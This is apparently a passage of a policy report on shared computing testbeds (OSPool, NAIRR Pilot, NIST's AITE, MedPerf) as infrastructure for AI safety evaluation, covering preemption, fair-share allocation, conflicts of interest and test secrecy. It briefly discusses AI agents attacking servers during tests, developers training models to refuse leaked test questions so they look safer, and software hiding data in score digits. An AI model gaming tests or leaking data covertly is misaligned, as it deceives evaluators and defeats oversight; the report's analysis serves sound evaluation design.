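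*Campus Services and the Contributor Community* (Cartwright, Koch and Rynge, 2026) reports that the Open Science Pool had more than 100 contributing institutions, with about 145 sites, in June 2026. Over the previous year, the pool had completed nearly 390 million jobs for 280 research projects, using around 340 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour). For comparison, ACCESS, the American programme that connects researchers with shared computing, reported more than 280 million compute hours for 2021.

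On 13 July 2026, 157 researchers used 840,000 core-hours, equivalent to 35,000 cores running all day. Only 75 sites supplied machines that day. The pool's average job over the year used less than one core-hour.

### What preemption costs long jobs

According to ACCESS's *OSPool* guide, when an owner interrupts a guest's job, HTCondor puts the job back in the queue. The job then restarts from the beginning unless the researcher's software has saved a checkpoint, a record of its progress from which it can resume.

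The most detailed measurements of preemption are several years old. For *Discovering Job Preemptions in the Open Science Grid* (2018), Zhang, Bockelman and colleagues recorded the status of every pilot job once a minute for more than 80 days. Of about 2.3 million runs, 30.37 percent ended in preemption. About 27 percent of the pilots lost their machine at least once, and one lost it 123 times. Around 40 percent of preemptions came within the first hour.

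These figures somewhat overstate how often owners reclaimed machines, because Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish preemption from hardware failures or jobs that used too much memory, and counted all three together. The rate also varied greatly between sites, since some did not allow preemption. But Zhang and colleagues found that preempted jobs usually got no warning, and that few researchers' jobs saved checkpoints at the time.

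Long jobs suffer disproportionately, and a simple model shows why. Suppose interruptions arrive at random, on average once every 20 hours of running, and every interruption sends the job back to the start. A job that needs T hours of uninterrupted work will then take an average of 20 × (e^(T/20) − 1) hours of machine time:

| Uninterrupted work needed | Average machine time used |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour |
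| 10 hours | 13 hours |
| 20 hours | 34 hours |
| 72 hours | 712 hours, or about 30 days |

This interruption rate is an assumption, and Zhang and colleagues found that real preemptions come in bursts. But the pattern does not depend on the exact rate. Short jobs lose almost nothing, while a 72-hour attempt like those Epoch AI allowed each model on its mathematics benchmark would almost never finish.

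The OSPool would not accept such an attempt as a single job anyway, because it suspends standard jobs after 20 hours and long ones after 40. An evaluator would have to save the agent's progress regularly and run the attempt in pieces. This is straightforward if the agent's state is a conversation and some files, but harder if the agent is halfway through breaking into a simulated network, because the evaluator would also have to save the state of every machine on it.

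Failures are a further problem for jobs that need many processors. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that on two AI research clusters, larger jobs failed more often because they depended on more machines, and each failure wasted the work of more processors. The expected loss therefore grew with the square of the job's size. Large, high-priority jobs restarting after a failure could also push smaller jobs off their machines, and these interruptions accounted for 16 percent of the total loss from failures.

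Better scheduling can reduce these losses. *GFS* (2025) describes a scheduler for graphics processors that predicts how much capacity guests can safely use. After a large production cluster adopted it, evictions of guest jobs fell below 10 percent of runs on every type of processor. On one widely used type, they fell by about two thirds. The before and after measurements were nine months apart, so other changes may have contributed. The scheduler also controlled the whole cluster, whereas the OSPool has to work with the separate rules of more than a hundred sites.

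### Dividing the pool by past use

The OSPool allocates capacity by fair share, which gives a smaller claim to people who have recently used more. No committee compares the merits of projects. HTCondor's *Configuration for Central Managers* gives the formula for each user's recent use, P, which the software updates at short intervals:

P(new) = β × P(old) + (1 − β) × cores in use now, where β = 0.5^(Δt/h)

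Here Δt is the time since the last update and h is the half-life, which is one day by default. If someone with a P of 10 stops running jobs, P falls to 5 after one day and to 2.5 after two. New users start at the minimum, 0.5. HTCondor multiplies each user's P by a priority factor that an administrator can set for that user, then divides the machines among users in inverse proportion to the results.

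The manual works through an example with two users, equal priority factors and 100 cores. Ana is alone in the pool for 48 hours and uses every core, which brings her P to about 75. Ben then arrives with a P of 0.5 and more jobs than the pool can run. His claim is 75 ÷ 0.5, or 150 times as large as hers. If both keep submitting short jobs and HTCondor continuously redivides the cores, the formula gives these results:

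| Time since Ben arrived | Ana's P | Ben's P | Ana's cores | Ben's cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 75 | 0.5 | fewer than 1 | more than 99 |
| 1 hour | 73 | 3 | 4 | 96 |
| 6 hours | 65 | 15 | 18 | 82 |
| 24 hours | 52 | 36 | 41 | 59 |
| 48 hours | 49 | 45 | 48 | 52 |

Fair share suits a small evaluation group that needs many machines for a day, because a newcomer gets a large share without having to persuade anyone. It works less well later in an evaluation. UK AISI expanded its early tests when the first results were surprising. A group that did the same under fair share would have its lowest priority for machines when it most needed to investigate further, because it would have just used a lot of compute.

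The formula also leaves the administrator with considerable discretion. Priority factors are one example. HTCondor's *How To Configure Fair Share* explains that to give Ana twice as many machines as Ben in the long run, an administrator must set Ben's factor to four times hers. Doubling it is not enough, because Ana's greater use keeps raising her own P and cancels part of the advantage. (The main manual suggests raising a user's factor in order to give that user more cores, which is the wrong way round under its own rule.)

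An administrator can also set a floor, a minimum number of cores that HTCondor tries to give a user before serving anyone else. Because HTCondor counts use by user account by default, a group with ten accounts can get ten shares. An evaluator would want the operator to publish all these settings, especially if a developer contributed to the pool.

### What local control does to an evaluation

A single refusal does little harm in either system. If a GENI site refused an experiment, the researcher could try another, and HTCondor sends an interrupted job to the next suitable machine that is free. A contributor leaving altogether also does little harm. Two associate sites of Chameleon, a multi-site computer science testbed, closed in 2025, and Chameleon (2025) thanked their operators in a newsletter that also announced new services.

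This protection fails if every owner refuses the same project. PlanetLab's operator feared this when it kept hosts from choosing among experiments. The protection also fails if only one or two sites have the right hardware. The OSPool runs each job on a single machine, and Cartwright advises users who need more than one graphics processor per job to talk to the staff first. Many of the pool's 145 sites would be no use to an evaluator testing a large model. The pool is better suited to asking thousands of short questions of a model that fits on one graphics processor.

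Identical conditions are harder to provide. Cartwright calls the OSPool "the potluck of HTCondor pools" because its machines differ in processor speed, memory, network connection and local policy. *Seemless Utilization of Heterogeneous XSede Resources to Accelerate Processing* (2018) reports that a brain-imaging project's jobs took about 30 percent longer on the shared pool than similar jobs on reserved machines. A slowdown like this could lower the score of an AI agent with a time limit, as crowding could on PlanetLab, though it does not change the result of a brain scan.

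Operators usually respond by standardising the software. OSG tells researchers to package their programs in containers, which include everything a program needs, and to specify the hardware they require. Containers keep the software the same everywhere, but stricter hardware requirements match fewer machines, so researchers wait longer. Chameleon goes further by keeping each site's configuration under version control, according to a conference keynote (Chameleon, 2026). PlanetLab Europe only warned users that its testbed was not "an arena for repeatable experiments".

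Evaluators can solve part of the problem themselves by limiting an agent's steps instead of its hours. They also need to be careful about discarding interrupted attempts. Difficult tasks take longer, and longer attempts are more likely to be interrupted, so an evaluator who discarded the interrupted ones would lose many in which a model was making progress on something difficult, and might underestimate what it could do.

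Operators handle the need for reserved time in different ways. On PlanetLab Europe, the Sirius reservation service gave an experiment priority for only about half an hour, while other experiments kept running on the same machines. Chameleon lets users reserve whole machines in advance. A floor in HTCondor governs only how the pool divides the machines it currently has, so it cannot stop a university from taking back its own. For a week-long safety test, the owner would have to commit, in its agreement with the testbed, not to preempt the test during that week.

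Incident response is the hardest part to reconcile with local control. PlanetLab Central could halt its whole testbed by itself. In GENI, stopping an experiment at ten sites might have required action from ten administrators, each with an hour just to acknowledge the request. To address this, GENI had its main operations teams approve common procedures, while each team kept its own internal ones. If a site did not answer within the hour, the operations centre could contact someone more senior or cut the experiment off from GENI's core network.

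Cutting the connection limits the damage without the owner's cooperation, but it might not stop a machine that can also reach the internet through its university. An hour's delay is tolerable when a student's badly written program floods a network with traffic, but an AI agent attacking a stranger's server could do a great deal of damage in that time. A federated testbed for safety evaluation would therefore need every site to let the operator stop a guest's job directly.

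## The NAIRR Pilot: donated compute allocated by a public agency

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot is an American programme that gives researchers and teachers access to computers, cloud credits and AI models contributed by federal agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which also funded GENI, has coordinated the pilot since its launch in January 2024. Experts review each proposal, and a committee then decides which machine or service the project will get. The OSPool, by contrast, divides its machines by a formula, without comparing the merits of projects.

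The pilot serves AI research in general. For an evaluator, its advantages over the OSPool are that it includes clusters built to run large models and offers access to some models whose weights the developers keep private. Some of those developers also contribute to the pilot.

### What the contributors offered

Only federal agencies set the pilot's policies. According to the NAIRR Pilot, every agency that contributes resources has a representative on the steering committee. The committee appoints a programme office, also made up of agency representatives, which recruits partners and writes the rules on allocations and awards. Companies have no seat on either body, whereas PlanetLab gave its charter members permanent seats on its steering committee.

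NSF listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first private partners. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reported that the organisers planned a two-year pilot and expected federal agencies and private contributors each to provide tens of millions of dollars. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, described several of the offers:

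| Contributor | Offer at launch | What it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support | $24 million of it for computing on NVIDIA's DGX platform |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits, plus access to its models | Computing on Microsoft's Azure cloud |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits | Use of its models for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Applied research and courses at historically Black and minority-serving institutions |
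| Anthropic | Access for 10 researchers | Use of its models over the internet |

OpenAI's first offer is the only one in the table that explicitly includes safety and evaluation work. It would have funded few of the most demanding tests. A million dollars would pay for about four studies the size of Epoch AI's full set of attempts at its mathematics problems, or about fifty runs of the basic benchmark.

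The offers also changed over time. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for applicants, lists six cloud providers. Three of them, NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, were on pause in January 2026. The slides don't explain why, but the companies may have supplied everything they had promised for the two years. The platform behind the largest offer in the table was therefore unavailable to anyone who applied that month.

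The rest of the pool consists of government-funded machines. Five systems at university computing centres had a total of 1,360 graphics processors of NVIDIA's H100 generation, which can run large models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many of the pilot's computing resources come from systems NSF already had. ACCESS also allocates time on some of these machines, so the pilot's applicants share them with other users. The pilot's list also includes Chameleon and FABRIC.

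### From proposal to allocation

Dahan and colleagues describe the procedure, which would work like this for a group that wanted to test a model:

1. The group checks that it is eligible. Everyone on the project must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, although most resources do not require citizenship. Microsoft tells applicants that nonprofits qualify, as do small businesses with federal grants. A foreign evaluator would need an American partner, and its own staff could not use the machines from abroad.
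2. It submits a proposal of about three pages, with its scientific goal, a calculation of the compute it needs, and a plan for publishing the results.
3. Two or more experts review the proposal in a roughly monthly round. They consider whether it fits the pilot's focus areas, whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready and experienced enough, and whether it needs the resources it has requested.
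4. A matching committee assigns each successful proposal to a machine or service. Every resource provider has a representative on this committee, which may change the amount or offer a different resource.
5. The pilot notifies the group within three months of its application. The provider then takes one to three weeks to set up access.
6. The group has 12 months to use its allocation. It must report on its progress and make its research products openly available.

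In the slowest case, the group would wait almost four months to run its first test. Dahan and colleagues also tell researchers to apply only when they are ready to start immediately. That is awkward for an evaluator waiting for a new model, because only the developer knows the release date.

Start-Up allocations are a faster route for small projects. Each lasts up to three months on a single resource, and the pilot reviews applications within two weeks. An evaluator could use one to measure how much compute a test needs before making a full request, since reviewers expect applicants to show their calculations.

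Suppose a group wants to give a model five attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks, and each attempt takes two hours on eight graphics processors. It needs 100 × 5 × 2 × 8 = 8,000 processor-hours. If the matching committee grants half of that, the group can make only two attempts at half the tasks and three at the rest. For a task that the model solves on one attempt in four, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.75^n after n attempts:

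| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 5 | 76% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 2 | 44% |

The group would now miss about half of the tasks of this difficulty that the model can sometimes solve, compared with about a quarter under the original plan. The committee might overlook this if it thinks of the new plan as a smaller version of the same study.

### How many projects, and how many on safety

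The pilot grew quickly. It chose its first 35 projects in May 2024 (CDO Magazine, *35 Projects to Receive Compute Resource Support Under NSF’s NAIRR Pilot*, 2024). By September 2025, when NSF invited bids for a permanent operator, it had served more than 400 research teams (CPS-VO, *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*). A year later, NSF put the total at over 800 research projects. An announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center gave a count of about 900 research teams and educators (Bruch, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, 2026).

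Neither September 2026 announcement gave the number of applications, the total compute granted or the share of projects on AI safety. The number of projects is a poor guide to how much compute evaluators received, because one project might have used a few hundred dollars' worth of credits and another a large cluster for months. The pilot publishes a list of its awards, so someone could count the safety projects. But without the number of rejected proposals, that count would not show whether evaluators were less likely to be accepted than other applicants.

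Safety became less prominent in the pilot's stated priorities. In *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot*, NSF emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" for the first call and treated other subjects as secondary. In May 2024, the University of Rhode Island's staff notice *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* still named AI safety among the pilot's focus areas, alongside cancer treatment, agriculture and manufacturing. The January 2026 list instead mentions AI "interpretability, security and trust", in an item that begins with scientific discovery.

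An evaluator could still make a good case under the new list. Dahan and colleagues give benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security and trust as an example of a suitable project. But a proposal to study whether a model deceives its users would have matched the first call's main subject, whereas the applicant now has to persuade reviewers that deception is a question of trust.

### A permanent operator without a permanent supply

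The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would set up and run an operations center for NAIRR with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF awarded $35 million over five years for the center.

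The operations center will coordinate the resource providers, run a single website for users, provide support and training, and set up a user forum. It will also take over suitable functions from the pilot. Both institutions running the center already supply machines to the pool. Because neither is a major AI developer, this dual role matters less to an evaluator than it would if OpenAI or Google ran the center.

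The $35 million award covers operations, management and coordination, but not research or the purchase of infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for bids. Agencies and companies must still provide the machines and compute credits.

Congress provided $30 million for NAIRR in the 2026 fiscal year, the same amount NVIDIA originally offered, according to a budget summary from the University of Colorado. Funding for later years depends on annual negotiations over NSF's whole budget, which have become volatile. NSF received $8.75 billion for 2026, but the president requested $3.96 billion for 2027 and the House bill proposed $7 billion, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from COSSA, an association that represents the social sciences. AI was still a priority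 within the president's smaller request. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asked for $655 million for AI across the agency.

The CREATE AI Act could give NAIRR a firmer basis by establishing it in statute. The bill would also establish testbeds for AI in a joint project with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced it in 2026 after earlier versions had failed to pass (FedScoop, *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*). If the bill passed, Congress would still have to fund the programme each year.

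### Awards that expire and credits that work in one place

The *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* said that projects in the first call should finish within six months. The current limit of 12 months is long enough for most single evaluations. But a test is most informative when the evaluator repeats it under the same conditions on the developer's next model. An evaluator whose award has ended by then must apply again, wait again, and perhaps accept a different machine.

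Under Adan and colleagues' rule, a year on a government-funded cluster probably gives an evaluator something close to infrastructure authority, as long as the host honors the award. A company's credits give weaker authority. The pause on three clouds may have affected only new applicants, but anyone who had built a test on one of them and hoped to repeat it with a second award would have had to move the test elsewhere.

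The exploratory testing in AEF-1 also requires a way to extend an allocation. ACCESS lets a project's managers request a supplement to an existing allocation. A testbed for safety evaluation would need a similar process that produces decisions in days. If a decision took as long as a NAIRR application can, the model might be in public use before follow-up testing began.

Credits also make a group dependent on the company that issued them, because they can be spent only there. A group with Azure credits has to learn Azure's tools, store its data there and adapt its software. If its next award is on a university cluster, it must do much of this again. Changing machines could also affect the results.

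Model credits are even more restrictive. OpenAI's credits pay for tests of OpenAI's models, so a group that wants to compare four developers needs an arrangement with each of them. If one declines, the evaluator has to leave that developer out of the comparison. Some contributors are less restrictive. Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, lets researchers bring their own models, according to a list of the pilot's partners on Glenn Lockwood's website. This helps researchers test models whose weights are public, but not those whose weights are private.

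### When the contributor built the model under test

A company can both contribute to NAIRR and develop the model that a project wants to test. The pilot's structure gives some protection against this conflict of interest. Companies do not sit on the bodies that make policy, and Dahan and colleagues describe peer review as a separate step before matching.

The conflict could do harm in the matching committee, which includes a representative from every provider. If a group asked for OpenAI credits to test whether an OpenAI model helps people build weapons, OpenAI's representative could learn of the plan before the work began and would take part in a process that can reduce the request or move it elsewhere. The slides contain no evidence that a company has misused this position, and a provider does need to be involved, if only to confirm that it has the capacity. But the procedure described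 in the slides doesn't require representatives with a stake in the results to withdraw.

Applicants to the pilot who request only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the non-government partners. A group testing a model with public weights on a university cluster could therefore keep its plans from the developer during review and matching. This protection ends at the award, when the pilot lists the lead researcher on its website with information about the allocation. It also doesn't help a group that needs a private model, because requesting the developer's credits would make the group visible to the developer.

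A testbed could extend the safeguard fairly easily. The operator could pool the developers' credits and tell each company only how much capacity the approved projects need from it, without naming the projects. It could also delay the public listing until the test is over. The developer might still recognise the test from the questions sent to its model, so these measures would hide the applicant's identity better than the nature of the work.

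The pilot's main rule on publication is that research products must be openly available. This gives an evaluator good grounds to refuse a contributor who wants a study kept unpublished. The rule protects the evaluator less clearly against a contributor's own terms of service, which a researcher may also have to accept to use the credits. An evaluator would want the operator to state which terms prevail.

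An openness rule can also require too much disclosure for safety work. Read literally, the rule would require evaluators to publish private test tasks like SecureBio's and transcripts of successful attacks, if these count as research products. A safety testbed would need to require publication of the findings but let evaluators withhold dangerous details and reusable test questions.

In the pilot's Deep Partnerships, a company works closely with the researchers whose proposal it supports. This suits a team that wants help with unfamiliar hardware, but a team assessing that company's model would lose some of the independence that makes its results credible.

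### Ranking proposals or admitting a type of work

An operator that admitted projects by type would publish a definition of the work it supports and accept every project that met it. For example, it could admit any safety test of a released model if the evaluator is independent of the developer and has passed a security and ethics check. No panel would rank a study of deception against a study of hacking. PlanetLab worked somewhat like this, since it checked institutions and then let their staff approve experiments.

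Admission by type appeals to evaluators mainly because it gives a panel fewer opportunities to reject an unwelcome question. Expert reviewers in AI often have past or present ties to developers, because the field is small and the companies employ much of it. A reviewer may also sincerely think a test is uninteresting because most people expect the model to pass. That is a reasonable ground for rejecting a scientific proposal but a poor one for rejecting a safety test, which is useful partly because it checks what people already believe. Admission by type can also be faster, since staff can compare an application with a definition without waiting for a monthly round.

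The case for expert review is strongest when machines are scarce. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's 136 H100 processors could supply at most about 1.19 million processor-hours in a year, enough for 148 evaluations at 8,000 hours each, the size used in the earlier example. If 300 groups qualified and shared the machine equally, each would get slightly less than 4,000 hours and would have to run the weaker version of its test. A review panel could instead choose 148 groups and give each the full 8,000 hours.

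Reviewers also catch mistakes that a definition cannot rule out. A group may underestimate its memory needs by a factor of ten, or design a test that cannot distinguish a safe model from one that misinterpreted the task. If nobody notices, the group wastes its allocation and may publish a misleading result.

Admitting projects by type also leaves room for discretion, because someone has to define the type. The change in NAIRR's focus areas shows how a programme can alter its priorities without rejecting any proposals. If access to compute depends on being labelled safety evaluation, applicants also have a reason to describe ordinary product benchmarking that way, and staff will have to judge the doubtful cases.

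NAIRR's own criteria suggest a compromise, since most of them concern feasibility, readiness and need, which reviewers can assess without deciding whether the question is important. Dahan and colleagues remind applicants that a request for resources differs from a typical research proposal. A safety testbed could go further and tell reviewers to ignore importance once a project meets the definition. It could admit small projects by type, up to a fixed number of hours, and reserve technical review for large ones. If too many large projects passed, a lottery among them would give each winner enough compute and would be hard for a contributor to influence. But it would sometimes leave out the most urgent test, so the operator would need a small reserve for emergencies and a published rule for using it.

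The Center for AI Safety, an American charity that works to reduce the risks of AI, uses a simpler approach. It gives outside AI safety researchers free use of a compute cluster and chooses the users itself. Safety evaluators there do not compete with projects in crop science or cancer research, and they do not need a committee of cloud companies to place their projects. The charity can also keep supporting a group for as long as it approves of the work and has the money.

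The charity decides what counts as safety research, which applicants are good enough and how long they may keep access. An evaluator who disagrees with the charity about which risks matter has less chance of getting in, and one who depends on the cluster has a reason not to criticise the charity's own research. NAIRR divides these decisions among agencies, reviewers and providers, which limits the influence of any one body's opinion but means an evaluator has to satisfy all of them.

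## NIST's AITE and MedPerf: two ways to keep test data secret

Some safety tests work only while their questions stay private, so an openness rule like NAIRR's does not suit them. Developers train AI models on text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, the model may repeat the answers from memory, and its score then no longer measures what it can work out.

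Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them before, but 40 of the questions were in its training data. It answers those 40 from memory and solves about 30 of the other 60, so it scores about 70 instead of 50. An evaluator can't tell from the score alone how many answers the model remembered and how many it worked out.

On a test of a dangerous ability, this error exaggerates the danger. It is worse on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A developer that trains on the test's questions, even by accident, may teach the model to refuse those questions and little else, which makes the model look safer than it is.

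Scale AI and the AI centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed DualChem, a safety test that they keep private for this reason. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tried the test on roughly 30 advanced models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. If Scale published the questions, a developer could train its model to refuse all 600 without changing how it handles any others.

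If an evaluator sends test questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record them, even if they were never put on the internet. AITE, a NIST programme, and MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, address this by having someone other than the developer run the model. AITE brings the models and the data together at NIST, while MedPerf sends the models to the hospitals that hold the data.

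### What participants give AITE, and what they get back

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a centrally managed testbed with two kinds of participant. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), a data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task for models to perform on it. A model provider submits a model. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and scores them.

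Neither participant needs to see what the other has submitted. The data provider learns how well leading models do its task, and the model provider learns how its model compares with others on the same data. NIST holds both the data and the models. It promises in the programme's FAQ, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, to protect them as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material.

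Anyone who accepts the rules and the Participation Agreement can apply. Models must work with AITE's programming interface. NIST tests them in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, whereas NAIRR has reviewers rank proposals. NIST is more selective about data providers, and in the early phases it chooses them by how easy their tests would be to add and how much impact the tests would have. An outside evaluator with a private set of questions would apply as a data provider, and NIST could reject it because the test was hard to automate.

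NIST publishes the results on a leaderboard that lists each model with its score and the uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* says the results of all submitted systems will appear with the names of the organisations that submitted them. This rule gives the public strong protection, because a developer cannot publish a good result and hide a bad one.

How well the rule works depends on whether participants can withdraw. NIST's road map and FAQ do not address this, which leaves the question to the Participation Agreement. If a developer could withdraw after learning its score but before publication, it could hide a poor result. Data providers might have better reasons to withdraw, such as discovering that their data identified someone. A testbed could let them remove the data from future tests while keeping the scores already published.

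### How far AITE is a safety evaluation

AITE does not yet evaluate safety in the sense that matters to most outside safety evaluators. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the programme as focused on "AI model safety analysis", but NIST's own documents describe it as a way to measure performance. All three of its first tasks are image analysis:

| Test | What the model must do | Trials | Example model's score (lower is better) |
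|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Estimate whether a measurement image shows two quantum dots (tiny structures that trap electrons), one or none | 641 | 0.27 mean squared error |
| Genome variant curation | Judge whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of DNA sequencing data | 10,000 | 0.56 average error rate |
| Public safety events | Decide from three video frames whether they show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.07 detection cost |

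The scores come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, which in mid-August 2026 listed only one model, under the name "Example Model 1". NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026), the specification for the genome test, defines the score as the average of two error rates: how often the model accepts a list that contains a mistake, and how often it rejects a correct one. The example model did worse than 0.50, the score a program would get by giving the same answer every time without looking at the image.

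That is useful for a laboratory that wants to automate this work. The public safety test is also somewhat relevant to harm, since people could die if a system overlooks a fire. But none of the tests checks whether a model deceives its users, breaks into computers or helps someone make a weapon. NIST also warns in its FAQ that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones.

NIST does test for such dangers in its AI centre, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often gave the centre versions with reduced safeguards. AITE has a different purpose and belongs to a different part of the institute, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division.

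An evaluator could still use a testbed like AITE for safety work. NIST eventually wants to run hundreds of tests, and a private set of questions like DualChem's would suit its format of fixed inputs and scored answers. The data provider would hold much of the design authority, because it would choose the task and write the questions, and NIST would hold the infrastructure authority. The format is much less suitable for an investigation that changes as it goes along, like UK AISI's early tests. NIST plans to automate AITE fully, and an automated queue gives an expert no obvious way to try something else.

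### How a model reaches a hospital through MedPerf

Hospitals have stronger reasons than most data owners not to hand over their records. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) lists three: liability if someone steals or misuses the data, privacy laws, and the damage to public trust if patients become identifiable. A hospital must also pay to put its records into a usable form. It may bear more of the risk and receive less of the benefit than the company that built the model.

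MedPerf therefore leaves the records where they are. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that also develops tests of AI hardware, created the platform with contributors from more than 20 companies, 20 academic institutions and nine hospitals. A benchmark committee defines each test, data owners (usually hospitals) hold the records, and model owners supply the models. A server tracks who has registered what.

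A test goes through these steps:

1. The committee registers its benchmark as a set of software containers. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), a comparison of medical data platforms, lists containers for preparing data, for reference models and for calculating scores. An administrator must approve the benchmark.
2. Each hospital prepares its records with the committee's software and registers the resulting dataset. The records themselves stay in the hospital.
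3. Each developer puts its trained model in a container and registers it.
4. The benchmark's administrators approve the pairing of a model with a dataset.
5. The hospital runs the model on its own machines. It needs no network connection while the model runs, so it can cut the machine off from the outside world.
6. Someone at the hospital checks the results and approves their release to the body in charge of the benchmark, as MLCommons explains in its description of the platform.

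The hospital can protect its patients both by controlling the machine and by deciding what leaves it, and it has little to inspect. Karargyris and colleagues compare this kind of testing with federated training, in which hospitals jointly train a model and send back changes to its weights. Scores generally contain orders of magnitude less information than those changes, so they reveal much less about any patient.

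This protection weakens if the developer offers a model only over the internet. Karargyris and colleagues say that MedPerf can support such models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, through services that guarantee compliance with privacy law. But the hospital would then send patient data to a company's servers and rely on the company's promises. An evaluator who sent secret test questions this way would reveal them to the party most able to train on them.

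### Forty-one models at 32 sites

MedPerf's largest published study is the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition between programs that outline brain tumours on medical scans. Zenk, Baid and colleagues' *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) explains that FeTS addressed a problem with such competitions, which usually rely on small, carefully chosen datasets from only a few hospitals. A program can do well on those datasets and fail on scans from a hospital with different scanners or patients.

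The organisers used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. If every model ran at every site, that made 1,312 evaluations on machines the organisers did not control. They set up their own MedPerf server for the challenge. Synapse, a research platform run by the nonprofit Sage Bionetworks, handled registration, terms of use and the leaderboards, and stored the models and some demonstration data.

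The study is good evidence that a federated test can work on this scale. The smaller pilots that Karargyris and colleagues also report are weaker evidence about secrecy. They covered brain tumours, pancreas scans and the stages of surgical operations, but the first two used public datasets, with each "data owner" representing one public source. These pilots showed that the software ran, but did not test whether a wary hospital would accept it.

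Participants also reported that the documentation was thin and that MedPerf gave so little information about each dataset that administrators had to inspect pairings of models and datasets by hand before approving them. MedPerf also recorded few details about errors. A developer whose model crashes on an ordinary testbed can look at the input that caused the crash, but in MedPerf the developer may not see that input, so the error log needs enough detail to diagnose the failure without revealing the patient. Karargyris and colleagues say that MLCommons has since thoroughly revised the documentation.

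The study's scale would be hard to repeat with the largest AI models, because MedPerf's hospitals supply their own computing power. A single consumer graphics card can be enough for medical images, as it was in the Barcelona ultrasound study. But a model that needs eight high-end processors would need eight at every site, or 256 for 32 sites testing at once.

### MedPerf since the challenge

MLCommons has continued to develop MedPerf, mainly to give owners more control and make the data more consistent. In a proof of concept, it let owners of datasets and models attach their own usage policies, which the software enforced. A hospital could presumably use such a policy to allow one study and refuse another, the kind of choice that PlanetLab's operator discouraged. Too few hospitals might then agree to take part in tests that could embarrass a supplier.

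Consistency is harder to achieve in a federated test because each hospital prepares its own data. MLCommons has built tools that check the data for obvious mistakes before a test begins. But *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* found in September 2026 that MedPerf relies on each benchmark's own preparation software and lacks a complete way to translate between hospitals' formats and terms.

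The biggest recent change came in August 2026, when Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf that runs tests in Google's cloud. It uses confidential computing, which isolates a job from the other software on a machine. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that this version exposes neither the patient data nor the model's code during a test. A hospital that uses this version presumably has to let its data leave the building in protected form, which some hospitals joined MedPerf to avoid.

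### Whom the participants have to trust

The two systems divide control as follows:

| | AITE | MedPerf |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the compute | NIST | Each hospital, or a cloud provider |
| Who decides on admission | NIST | The benchmark's administrators |
| Who holds the test data | The data provider and NIST | The hospital |
| Who receives a copy of the model | NIST | Every hospital that tests it |
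| Who can hold back a result | NIST | The hospital |

AITE requires complete trust in one institution. An intruder who broke into NIST's testbed would put every secret dataset and submitted model at risk, just as a break-in at PlanetLab Central put every PlanetLab machine at risk. In its road map, NIST aims to make the finished programme secure enough to accept operational data that is already controlled unclassified information. A cautious data provider would want to know how the current protection differs from what NIST plans.

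With MedPerf, a hospital keeps its records to itself but has to run a stranger's software on a machine that can read them. Disconnecting the machine from the network removes most of the danger that the software will leak records. A malicious program could still hide a little information in the last digits of a score, so it would be sensible to round scores before releasing them.

Developers take a greater risk with MedPerf than with AITE. A company that enters its model in a 32-site test may be giving away 32 copies, and the model is only as safe as the least careful hospital keeps it. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge that sending models to evaluation sites may itself pose a risk. That risk is tolerable for a university's tumour program, but a company is unlikely to send the weights of its most valuable model to 32 sites.

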